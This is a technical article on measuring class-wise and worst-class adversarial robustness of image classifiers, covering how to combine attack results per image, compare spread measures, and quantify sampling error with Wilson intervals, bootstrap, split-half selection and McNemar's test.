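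A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because the people who design it usually also built the defence. Croce and colleagues cite 2020 work by Tramèr and colleagues, who examined defences that their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks and broke many of those defences with new ones. Reports should combine the results of AutoAttack and any adaptive attack image by image, counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under both.

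## Computing robust accuracy for each class and for the worst class

The evaluator can compute class-wise robust accuracy from the same attack run that gives the average. That run determines whether the model classifies each test image correctly under attack, so the evaluator only has to record each result with the image's true class. In the example that Croce and colleagues print, RobustBench's standard command returns only the clean accuracy and the average robust accuracy, so the evaluator has to call the attack directly.

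### The per-image record and the formulas

The per-image record is a table with one row per test image. Each row lists the image's position in the test set, its true class, and whether the model classifies the image correctly when unaltered and under each attack.

Let sᵢ be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly both unaltered and under every attack, and 0 otherwise. Let K be the number of classes, n the number of test images, and nₖ the number of test images whose true class is k. Then

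$$\mathrm{RA}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}s_i\qquad\qquad \mathrm{RA}_{\text{worst}}=\min_{k}\ \mathrm{RA}_k\qquad\qquad \mathrm{RA}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\mathrm{RA}_k$$

These are the class-wise, worst-class and average robust accuracy. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, define the same quantities over every permitted change to the input, but an evaluator can test only the changes that the attacks try. The average, each class-wise figure and the lowest class-wise figure are therefore all upper bounds on the true values.

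To get the figures:

1. Run the full AutoAttack ensemble on the whole test set, without shuffling, and keep the altered images.
2. Classify the altered images and note for each one whether the prediction matches the true class.
3. Group the rows by true class and compute the share of survivors in each group.
4. Take the lowest share, and report which class it belongs to.

The denominator for each class's robust accuracy is the number of images in that class, including those the model misclassifies unaltered. Dividing only by the number of correctly classified images gives a higher figure, and inflates it most for hard classes. Images must be grouped by their true class, not their predicted class. The altered images are best stored as floating-point numbers, because rounding the pixel values to save an ordinary image file can undo a change that barely caused a misclassification.

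The third formula also serves as a check, because the weighted mean of the class-wise robust accuracies must equal the average exactly. The weights matter when class sizes differ, as they can in a random sample of ImageNet. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) ran the equivalent check on a different robustness score and found no numerical error on any of 22 models.

Clean accuracy does not reliably predict which class will have the lowest robust accuracy. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) plot each class's clean and robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Cats have the lowest accuracy on both measures, but deer have the largest drop from clean to robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues also saw accuracy on deer drop sharply under ℓ∞ attacks, but not under ℓ2 attacks, so the pattern also depends on the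 threat model.

### Combining attacks within each class

Suppose an evaluator has run two attacks, A and B, each on the full test set of four cats, four dogs and four cars. "Yes" means the model's prediction is correct.

| Image | True class | Unaltered | Attack A | Attack B | Survives both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cat | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 | cat | yes | yes | no | no |
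| 3 | cat | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | cat | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | dog | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | dog | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | dog | yes | no | no | no |
| 8 | dog | no | no | no | no |
| 9 | car | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | car | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 11 | car | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 12 | car | yes | yes | no | no |

An evaluator who kept only the class-wise accuracy under each attack might take the lower of the two accuracies for each class. The fourth column below shows the result, and the last column shows the correct value, calculated from the record.

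| Class | Attack A | Attack B | Lower of the two | Image by image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| dog | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| car | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Average | 58.3% | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Worst class | dog, 25% | dog, 25% | dog, 25% | cat, 0% |

The model's robust accuracy on cats is 0%, because each attack breaks the two cats that the other misses. With the shortcut, dogs appear to be the worst class at 25%, so both the class and its accuracy are wrong.

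This error only ever goes in one direction. Write sᵢₐ for whether image i survives attack a. For any class,

$$\min_{a}\ \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}s_{ia}\ \ \ge\ \ \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\min_{a}\ s_{ia}$$

The left side uses one attack for the whole class, while the right side uses the best attack for each image. The two are equal only if a single attack breaks every image in the class that any of the attacks can break.

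AutoAttack avoids this mistake automatically because it runs its attacks in sequence. In the toy example, attack B would run only on the images that survived attack A (1, 2, 5 and 9 to 12), and the final column would be the same. The mistake can happen when someone runs the four attacks separately or adds an adaptive attack later. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) combines results correctly. Besides AutoAttack accuracy, it reports an "ensemble" accuracy that counts an image as robust only if the model is right on the unaltered image and under four other attacks, a rule that also works within a class.

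Published tables rarely allow a reader to do this afterwards, since they give one accuracy per attack. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, compare about ten training methods under several attacks. For one of them, balance adversarial training, the worst CIFAR-10 class has 20.7% accuracy under AutoAttack but 19.5% under a 30-step attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which targets the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong one. The combined figure can't be above 19.5%, and may be well below it, but only the per-image records would show how far. (AutoAttack is normally the stronger of the two, so a result like this is also a reason to check the AutoAttack run.)

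### Why the worst class needs the strong attack

A weak attack overstates average robust accuracy, and it can overstate worst-class robust accuracy by much more. Zhang and colleagues report both figures for four WideResNet-34-10 models on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 8/255. Each model was trained with a different method: standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART, or TRADES-AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps, and CW-20 takes 20 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Each cell gives average and then worst-class robust accuracy, in percent.

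| Model | PGD-20 | CW-20 | AutoAttack | Fall from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 55.90 / 29.90 | 54.29 / 28.30 | 52.46 / 24.40 | 3.4 / 5.5 |
| TRADES | 55.32 / 27.10 | 53.92 / 24.80 | 52.51 / 23.20 | 2.8 / 3.9 |
| MART | 56.22 / 32.50 | 52.79 / 25.70 | 50.95 / 22.00 | 5.3 / 10.5 |
| TRADES-AWP | 59.20 / 28.80 | 57.14 / 26.50 | 56.18 / 25.80 | 3.0 / 3.0 |

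MART has the highest worst-class robust accuracy of the four models under PGD-20, 2.6 points above the next model, but the lowest under AutoAttack. On this evidence, a paper that used only PGD-20 could have mistakenly presented MART as a way to improve weak classes.

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers MART's average robust accuracy by about 5 points, which moves it from second place to fourth, but lowers its worst-class accuracy by 10.5 points. The drop in the average is therefore some indication of the worst-class loss, but understates it. Readers also can't apply a fixed correction to PGD figures, because TRADES-AWP loses only 3.0 points on its worst class.

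Most of MART's drop comes from the change of loss. Switching from PGD-20 to CW-20, with the same number of steps, accounts for 6.8 of the 10.5 points. This fits the earlier comparisons of attacks, in which changing the loss mattered more than improving the search. MART's training seems to make cross-entropy a poor objective for the attacker, especially in MART's weak classes.

In all four models, the worst class lost a larger share of its surviving images than the full test set did. For MART, the worst class lost about a third and the full test set a tenth. A likely reason is that many surviving images in a weak class are close to a decision boundary, where a somewhat better search is enough to find a perturbation that the model misclassifies.

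The final order is uncertain, because MART's 22.0% and TRADES's 23.2% differ by 12 of the 1,000 test images in each class, and there is only one trained model per method. The size of MART's fall is much more certain, because both attacks used the same model and images. Croce and colleagues also found that a different MART model had an unusually large spread between classes for its average accuracy, which is consistent with a large fall.

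### Other measures of how uneven a model is

The worst class is a single class, and papers often add a measure that uses more of them. Four are common:

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-10% robust accuracy | Mean of RAₖ over the lowest-scoring tenth of the classes | A class with no robustness at all, if the others in the tenth do better |
| Gap | Highest RAₖ minus lowest RAₖ | Everything between the two extremes |
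| Variance | Mean squared distance of RAₖ from the mean over classes | Whether weak classes rose or strong ones fell |
| Relative standard deviation | Square root of the variance, divided by the mean | Whether the differences shrank or only the average rose |

**Worst-10% robust accuracy**, the accuracy over the worst tenth of classes, is meant for datasets with many classes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by a full percentage point. Zhang and colleagues list ten CIFAR-100 models, and the worst class of each has 1%, 2% or 3% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is one, two or three correctly classified images. With so many small classes, chance alone will push some class very low. Zhao and colleagues therefore report worst-10% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where this pools ten classes and 1,000 images, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of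 ImageNet with 200 classes and 50 test images in each. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of the classes is one class, so the measure is identical to worst-class robust accuracy.

A paper can also report the average robust accuracy of several of the weakest classes. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) does this for the worst 20% of classes, which is two classes on CIFAR-10, and reports the worst class separately. With standard adversarial training, the worst class has 23.5% and the two classes average 24.0%, so the second-weakest has 24.5%. With LCVaR, which shifts the training weight towards difficult classes, the average rises to 26.75%. The worst class has only 24.4%, so the second-weakest has 29.1%. Most of the improvement in the average therefore comes from the second-lowest class accuracy, which rises by 4.6 points, while the lowest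 rises by 0.9.

The gap between the best and worst class accuracies is easy to understand and uses only two classes. Pethick and colleagues report accuracies of 74% and 23% for the best and worst CIFAR-10 classes after adversarial training, a gap of 51 points. If a method narrows the gap to 45, readers can't tell from that number alone whether the worst class gained 6 points or the best class lost 6.

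**Variance** uses the accuracy of every class but has the same weakness, and its values are not always comparable across papers. The variance is 10,000 times as large when accuracies are in percent as when they are fractions. Some software also divides by K − 1 instead of K, which makes the standard deviation about 5% larger with ten classes. Papers should specify both the unit and the divisor.

Methods that aim for even accuracy across classes often lower accuracy on the strong classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) proposes a method with the lowest variance in its comparison, and reports large gains for cats and deer with a slight loss in some of the better classes. The loss was much larger when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the TRADES-AWP model from the table above with Fair Robust Learning, a method that Xu and colleagues designed to strengthen weak classes. Under AutoAttack,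 the worst class rose from 25.8% to 27.7%, while the average fell from 56.18% to 46.50%. The gap between them shrank by 11.6 points, but only 1.9 points of that came from improvement in the worst class. The mean of the other nine classes fell from 59.6% to 48.6%. This would probably be a large step towards fairness by every measure of spread, but hardly anyone choosing a model would want it.

**Relative standard deviation** is meant to prevent this by dividing the standard deviation by the average, so that a lower average gives a higher value for the same standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues, who call it normalised standard deviation, treat a lower value as better performance in fairness and robustness together. Their CIFAR-100 results show that dividing by the average can fail to prevent the problem. The two methods below are CFA, which adjusts the training attack to each class, and WAT,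 Li and Liu's worst-class adversarial training. Both use a ResNet-18 network, and the standard deviations are calculated from the other columns.

| Method | Average, AutoAttack | Worst 10% | Standard deviation | Relative standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFA | 25.83% | 4.90% | 17.5 points | 0.679 |
| WAT | 17.52% | 3.80% | 11.8 points | 0.674 |

WAT has a slightly lower relative standard deviation, and its standard deviation is a third lower. But its accuracy is also lower, both on average and in the weakest tenth of the classes. It is more even across classes only because its better classes are much weaker. So a measure of spread can accompany the average and worst-class accuracy, but can't replace either. The same is true of scores that combine those two accuracies, such as the one Li and Liu propose.

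### Are more robust models more even?

Two analyses of RobustBench models seem to contradict each other. In 2021, Croce and colleagues found a strong linear trend in which relative standard deviation fell as average robust accuracy rose. They concluded that making models more robust reduces the disparities between classes. In 2026, Shah and colleagues found that more robust models tended to have greater disparity, which they described as a tension between robustness and fairness.

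Their methods differ in almost every respect:

| | Croce and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | CIFAR-10 models, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 17 CIFAR-10 models for ℓ2, 5 ImageNet models for ℓ∞ |
| Figure for each class | Robust accuracy under a reduced attack | Mean confidence margin, with no attack |
| Measure of disparity | Standard deviation divided by mean | Highest class minus lowest class |
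| As overall robustness rises | Disparity falls | Disparity rises |

For this analysis, Croce and colleagues used only APGD with the targeted DLR loss instead of the full AutoAttack, with 3 target classes rather than 9 and 20 iterations for each rather than 100. They report that the results were within 0.5 points of the full evaluation on average. That is accurate enough for a trend across dozens of models, but the difference could be larger in a weak class, and they don't report it by class.

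Shah and colleagues work with the GREAT Score, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. For an image x with true class y, it is

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\cdot\;\max\Big\{\,p_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x),\ 0\Big\}$$

where the p's are the model's output scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the model is wrong, the image scores 0. If it is right, the score grows with its lead over the runner-up, up to about 1.25. The score is meant as a guaranteed lower bound on the ℓ2 size of the change needed to alter the prediction. The GF-Score method averages it within each class. This takes only one pass through the network per image, so it is very fast, but the result is a typical distance and not a share of surviving images.

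The choice between an absolute and a relative measure explains most of the disagreement. Shah and colleagues also calculate a Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is the mean difference between pairs of classes divided by twice the mean score, which makes it relative, like Croce and colleagues' measure. Their appendix lists the values for every model, and these rank correlations follow from the 17 CIFAR-10 models:

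| Measure of disparity | Correlation with overall GREAT Score | Correlation with robust accuracy on RobustBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest minus lowest class | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Gini coefficient | −0.81 | −0.67 |

In the same data, the absolute gap rises with robustness while relative inequality falls. The pattern is more consistent among the five ImageNet models, where each increase in robust accuracy comes with a larger gap and a smaller Gini coefficient. The 17 CIFAR-10 models are also the ones on RobustBench's ℓ2 leaderboard in 2021, and Croce and colleagues likewise found that relative standard deviation fell with robustness for ℓ2 models.

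A 2020 model by Wu and colleagues has the smallest gap between its best and worst classes of the 17 models, at 0.11, and Shah and colleagues call it the fairest. Its class scores run from 0.047 to 0.158, so the best class scores more than three times as high as the worst. The model with the highest overall score, by Augustin and colleagues, has a gap of 0.32, but its scores run from 0.335 to 0.654, a ratio of about two. Its weakest class scores about twice as high as the Wu model's strongest, so it would be odd to prefer the Wu model for the sake of the weak classes.

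Another problem with the gap in GREAT Scores is that it partly measures confidence. Rescaling a model's logits changes its score without changing any of its predictions. The Wu model has 73.66% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a model by Augustin and colleagues has 72.91%, yet their overall GREAT Scores are 0.105 and 0.488, and their gaps are 0.11 and 0.43. An unconfident model gets low scores in every class, so the gap between them can't be large. Croce and colleagues had already found that most of these models are underconfident, some far more than others. Shah and colleagues do rescale the logits to bring the scores closer to RobustBench's ranking, but they use one constant for all the CIFAR-10 models, which can't remove differences in confidence between them. They also calculated their published gaps before rescaling.

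The fall in relative standard deviation that Croce and colleagues report doesn't by itself show that the differences between classes got smaller in percentage points. Relative standard deviation also falls when the average rises and those differences stay the same. With a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, it is 0.375 at an average of 40% and 0.25 at 60%.

Zhao and colleagues' AutoAttack results suggest that this varies by dataset. The table shows ResNet-18 networks trained with methods that don't aim at class fairness. For each dataset, it compares standard adversarial training with the method that had the highest average among the four Zhao and colleagues tested. RSLAD and AdaAD both train a small network to imitate a larger robust one.

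| Dataset and method | Average | Standard deviation | Relative standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 46.4% | 17.9 points | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10, RSLAD | 51.3% | 15.6 points | 0.304 |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 21.8% | 16.3 points | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-100, AdaAD | 26.6% | 19.2 points | 0.721 |

On CIFAR-10 both measures fall as the average rises. On CIFAR-100 the standard deviation rises while the relative measure falls, the same pattern as with GF-Score, but here under a real attack. Part of the reason is probably arithmetic. When the average is low, many classes are near zero and can't be far apart, so a higher average gives them room to separate. Once the average is high, the best classes can't rise much further because they are close to 100%, and the others can catch up. Four pairs of numbers can't establish this explanation,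 but it would account for why the result depends on a model's average robust accuracy.

So the two results are compatible. In these collections, more robust models tend to have more even accuracy across classes relative to their average, but whether the gap in percentage points grows or shrinks depends on the dataset and the score. Neither result contradicts the finding of Xu and colleagues and Benz and colleagues that adversarial training widens the differences between classes. Shah and colleagues cite that finding in support of their own, but it compares robust models with ordinary ones rather than with each other.

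Both analyses also cover fairly old models. The 17 models in GF-Score date from 2021 or earlier, and none of the ℓ∞ models available to Croce and colleagues reached 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is still unknown whether the trend continues among RobustBench's current leaders, which are above 70%, but anyone with the weights and a per-image record could find out.

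## Error from a limited number of test images per class

A CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy on cats is measured on 1,000 test images of cats. Another 1,000 would give a slightly different figure, even with the same model and attack. Papers on robustness rarely quantify this variation. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, says that the evaluation literature mostly presents scores as exact measurements, without error bars. The AutoAttack tables of Zhang and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues have no error bars either.

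Everybody uses the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so sampling error matters only if a claim extends beyond them. A paper that says its method protects cats better presumably means cats in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this assumption explicit by treating test items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population.

### The standard error of a robust accuracy

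Let p be the share of images that would survive the attack if the supply of images were unlimited. For a single image, the result s is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Since s² equals s, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of n independent images add up to n·p(1 − p), and dividing the sum of the results by n divides its variance by n². So the standard error of a robust accuracy measured on n images is

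$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Evaluators don't know p, so they use the measured accuracy instead. With enough images, the measured accuracy is within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time.

An average robust accuracy of 50% over 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.5 points. (The formula overstates it by about 0.03 points for a typical CIFAR-10 model, because each class contributes a fixed number of images.) A single class has far fewer images. The table shows the standard error for a class with a robust accuracy of 25%.

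| Test images | Images per class | Standard error at 25% | Effect of one image on the class figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4.3 points | 1 point |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 6.1 points | 2 points |
| ImageNet, full validation set | 50 | 6.1 points | 2 points |
| ImageNet, RobustBench's sample of 5,000 | about 5 | 19 points | about 20 points |

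If two accuracies come from different images, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Two CIFAR-10 classes with accuracies around 30% must therefore differ by about 4 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, and two CIFAR-100 classes by nearly 13. Many published gains are smaller. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Zhao and colleagues report a worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 31.0% for their method and 29.5% for the best earlier one. By this formula, the 1.5-point lead is only 0.7 standard errors.

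The standard error covers only the choice of images. If the attack is weak, the formula gives a narrow range around the wrong value.

### Intervals for classes close to zero

The usual 95% interval, the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for the weakest classes. If the model correctly classifies 1 of 100 attacked images, the interval runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, which includes impossible negative accuracies. If it classifies none correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that includes an instruction not to report symmetric error bars that extend outside the possible range.

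The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For a measured accuracy p̂ and z = 1.96, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 1 survivor out of 100 it runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, and for none out of 100 from 0% to 3.7%.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters. Miller recommends the ordinary interval for evaluations with many items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test sets with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the ordinary 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, while Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to 95%. The simulations spread the true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, so these results average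 over easy and hard cases. For a CIFAR-100 class at 25%, the ordinary interval (16.5% to 33.5%) and the Wilson interval (17.5% to 34.3%) are nearly the same. They differ a lot near zero, where the worst CIFAR-100 classes are.

### Why the lowest class comes out too low

A confidence interval for one class assumes that the evaluator picked the class before looking at the results. The worst class is picked afterward, as the one with the lowest measured accuracy, and this adds a second error that makes the reported worst-class accuracy too low on average.

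Write μₖ for the true robust accuracy of class k and Yₖ for the measured one. The lowest measured value is never above Yₖ, whichever class k is. Its expected value is therefore never above μₖ for any k, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k Y_k\big]\ \le\ \min_k \mu_k$$

The bias is largest when the classes are equally hard. Suppose a test set has 100 classes with 100 images each, and a model's true robust accuracy is 25% on every class. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 4.33 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest measured accuracy is on average c standard errors below the true value, where c is 1.54 for 10 classes and 2.51 for 100. A paper would therefore report a worst-class accuracy of about 14% (25 − 2.51 × 4.33), even though the model has no weak class. The exact binomial distribution gives 14.7%.

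The effect is much smaller on CIFAR-10. If ten classes each had a true accuracy of 50% and 1,000 test images, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 47.6% on average.

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, make the same argument about a collection of image datasets with up to 400 groups each. They estimate the drop as σ√(2 ln G), where G is the number of groups and σ is the standard error. This formula is accurate only for extremely large G. For 100 groups it gives 3.03 standard errors instead of 2.51, so it overstates the bias here, but their main point, that the minimum falls as the number of groups increases, is correct.

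One possible remedy is to tune each method on the mean of its three worst groups instead of the single worst. In a test with 64 groups, this raised final worst-group accuracy on five of six datasets, but only two of the five gains were large compared with their standard errors.

In real models, accuracy differs between classes, and the bias depends on how many classes are close to the lowest. If one class is far below the rest, it will have the lowest measured accuracy on almost any set of test images, and the bias nearly disappears. This can distort comparisons between methods. In the CIFAR-10 results of Pethick and colleagues, the two weakest classes have robust accuracies of 23.5% and 24.5% with standard adversarial training, and 24.4% and 29.1% with LCVaR. If the two classes under standard training have the same true accuracy, the lower measured value will be about 0.8 points too low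 on average. The LCVaR model has a clear worst class and therefore almost no bias, so most of its 0.9-point gain on the worst class could be an artefact of taking the minimum.

More often, the distortion should make fairness methods look less effective than they are. A method that makes class accuracies more equal brings more classes close to the minimum, which increases the downward bias in measured worst-class accuracy.

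Measures of spread have the opposite bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the gap between the best and worst group and the variance, and found that sampling noise inflates them all. For ten equal classes at 50% with 1,000 images each, the expected gap is about 4.9 points, although the true gap is zero. The variance is easy to correct, because its expected value is the true variance plus the average squared standard error:

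$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y)\big]=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathrm{SE}_k^2$$

The evaluator subtracts the last term. For the CIFAR-100 model that Zhao and colleagues trained with standard adversarial training, this lowers the standard deviation from 16.3 points by less than half a point. The noise hardly matters there because the true differences between classes are so large. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation is therefore much better determined than the worst class is, although it measures the spread across classes instead.

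### CIFAR-100 and the move to the worst tenth

Of the ten CIFAR-100 models of Zhang and colleagues, one has a worst-class robust accuracy of 1%, six have 2% and three have 3%, so the highest and lowest results differ by only two images. The Wilson interval is 1.0% to 8.5% for the 3% result and 0.2% to 5.4% for the 1% result. Neither interval accounts for the class having been chosen because its accuracy was the lowest.

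Figures this low can occur even when no class is truly that weak. If a model has ten classes that each have a true robust accuracy of 5%, the lowest measured accuracy among them will average about 2% with 100 images per class, which is what Zhang and colleagues found for most of their models. The models may well have classes at 1% or 2%, but 100 images per class are too few to distinguish that from several classes at 5%.

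Zhao and colleagues pool the worst tenth of the classes, a practice they took from the paper that introduced CFA. On CIFAR-100, pooling ten classes instead of using only one lowers the standard error from 2.2 to 0.7 percentage points when robust accuracy is 5%.

This error is still large compared with some of the reported gains. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues' method has 5.6% robust accuracy on the worst tenth of classes and CFA has 4.9%, a difference of 0.7 standard errors assuming independent samples. With a MobileNet-v2, their method has 6.7% and the best earlier method has 4.0%. That difference is about 2.7 standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of test images.

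Pooling reduces the selection bias but doesn't remove it, because the evaluator still chooses the ten classes by their results. In the example with 100 equal classes at 25%, the worst tenth would average between 17% and 18%. This is better than 14%, but still more than 7 points too low.

### The ImageNet sample

Croce and colleagues randomly selected RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images once and published their identifiers, so every model is tested on the same images. This sample works well for estimating average robust accuracy because the standard error at 50% accuracy is only 0.7 percentage points.

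A worst-class figure from this sample would be meaningless. A simple random draw of this size leaves about five of the 1,000 classes with no images, and most of the others with between two and eight. Even with exactly five images per class, a model with a true robust accuracy of 50% in every class would misclassify all five under attack in about 31 classes, so its worst-class accuracy would be 0%. With a true accuracy of 75% in every class, this would still happen in about one class. By the Wilson interval, a class with all five images misclassified could have a true robust accuracy as high as 43%.

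Averaging over the worst tenth of classes doesn't solve this problem. In the same example with 50% robust accuracy in every class, the lowest 100 classes would be the 31 at 0% and 69 of those at 20%, with a mean of about 14%. Attacking the full validation set gives 50 images per class, but with so many classes, a model with 50% in each would still have an expected minimum of about 27%.

Some statistical methods handle groups this small by estimating all groups jointly instead of one at a time. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, and *SureMap* (2024) develops a related approach. Both deal with groups that share attributes, such as sex and age, so results for one group carry information about another. ImageNet classes don't come labeled with shared attributes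 like these, although an evaluator could perhaps use similarities between classes, such as several being dog breeds. It's simpler to merge classes into a few dozen broad categories before the attack and report the worst category instead of the worst class.

### A bootstrap within classes

The bootstrap estimates how much a figure would vary by drawing new test sets from the existing one. For the worst class, the evaluator starts from the per-image record and does the following:

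1. From each class, draw as many rows as the class has, with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the robust accuracy of each class from the drawn rows.
3. Record the lowest of these and the class it belongs to.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded minima as the ends of the interval.

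The evaluator has to find the minimum again in every resampling round, because resampling only the class that was worst in the original results gives an interval that doesn't account for the selection. Resampling doesn't require another attack run. A reader who has only the class-wise accuracies can do it too, because the number of correctly classified images in n rows drawn with replacement from a class follows a binomial distribution with the measured accuracy as its probability.

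Knowing which class was lowest in each resampling round is as useful as knowing the interval. If the same class is lowest in nearly every round, selecting the lowest class hardly matters and the interval is trustworthy. The two weakest classes in Pethick and colleagues' standard model have robust accuracies of 23.5% and 24.5%. Ignoring the other eight classes, the second would be lowest in about 30% of rounds, and the mean of the resampled minima would be about 23.1%, 0.4 points below the measured value. Adding that difference to the measured value gives a corrected estimate of 23.9%.

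The bootstrap fails badly when many classes have similar true accuracies. The measured accuracies already contain sampling noise, resampling adds more, and taking the minimum selects a class whose accuracy both have pushed down. In the example of 100 classes with a true accuracy of 25%, the measured minimum is about 14%, and the resampled minima would centre near 10%. The bootstrap interval would not contain the true value, and the bias correction would remove less than half of the bias.

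Lum and colleagues showed the same failure for the variance between groups. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people each, with true accuracies spread evenly from 10% to 90%, and found that the plain 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance only 15.4% of the time. Subtracting both layers of noise raised this to 94.9%. The minimum has no equally simple correction, because its bias depends on how the lowest true accuracies are spread.

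The bootstrap doesn't correct for small classes either. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found that bootstrap intervals stayed close to the ordinary ones even for small groups, so they had the same faults. The paper uses Bayesian intervals whenever a count is in single digits, which would include every worst class in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results.

### Choosing the class on one half and measuring it on the other

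Using one part of the test set to identify the worst class and the other part to measure its robust accuracy removes the selection bias.

1. Divide the images of each class at random into two equal halves, A and B.
2. Find the class with the lowest robust accuracy on half A, breaking ties at random.
3. Compute that class's robust accuracy on half B.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.
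5. Repeat with many random divisions and average again, so that the figure doesn't depend on one split.

For the 100 equal classes, the split-half figure averages 25%, which is correct. When the classes differ, the class with the lowest accuracy on half A may not be the true worst, and the figure is then too high on average. The ordinary minimum is too low on average, so reporting both gives a rough idea of where the true value lies.

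If the same class has the lowest robust accuracy in both halves, the split-half average equals the ordinary worst-class accuracy. This should usually happen for a CIFAR-10 model with a clear weak class. On CIFAR-100, each half has only 50 images per class, and several classes will often tie with no images surviving the attack. The split-half average can then be several points above the minimum. This gap is awkward in a results table, but it correctly reflects that the data don't identify the worst class.

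### Testing two models on the same class

In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a PreAct ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues compare WAT with their own method, FAAL, which gives extra weight during training to classes that are doing badly in the current batch. The worst class has 33.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with FAAL and 30.7% with WAT. Treating the two as unrelated samples of 1,000 images gives

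$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.337\times0.663}{1000}+\frac{0.307\times0.693}{1000}}\approx 0.021$$

The difference of 3.0 points is about 1.4 standard errors (p = 0.15), so on this calculation it could easily be due to the choice of images. FAAL's lead over the better CFA variant, which has 26.5%, is 3.5 standard errors and much less likely to have that cause.

The calculation is too pessimistic if both models have the same worst class, because they then faced the same 1,000 images. Some images are easy for both models and some are hopeless for both, and neither kind says anything about which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the images on which the models disagree. Let b be the number that survive only with the first model and c the number that survive only with the second. Then the test statistic is

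$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If b + c is below 25, an exact binomial test is better, and *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to it at that point. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of two medical image classifiers, gives its standard error as

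$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

If the worst class is the same for both models, the accuracies Zhang and colleagues report determine that b − c is 30, but they don't determine b + c. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on b + c. In the last row, the models' results are statistically independent.

| Images on which the models disagree | Only FAAL correct | Only WAT correct | Standard error | McNemar p-value |
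| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 65 | 35 | 1.0 points | 0.004 |
| 200 | 115 | 85 | 1.4 points | 0.04 |
| 300 | 165 | 135 | 1.7 points | 0.09 |
| 438 | 234 | 204 | 2.1 points | 0.17 |

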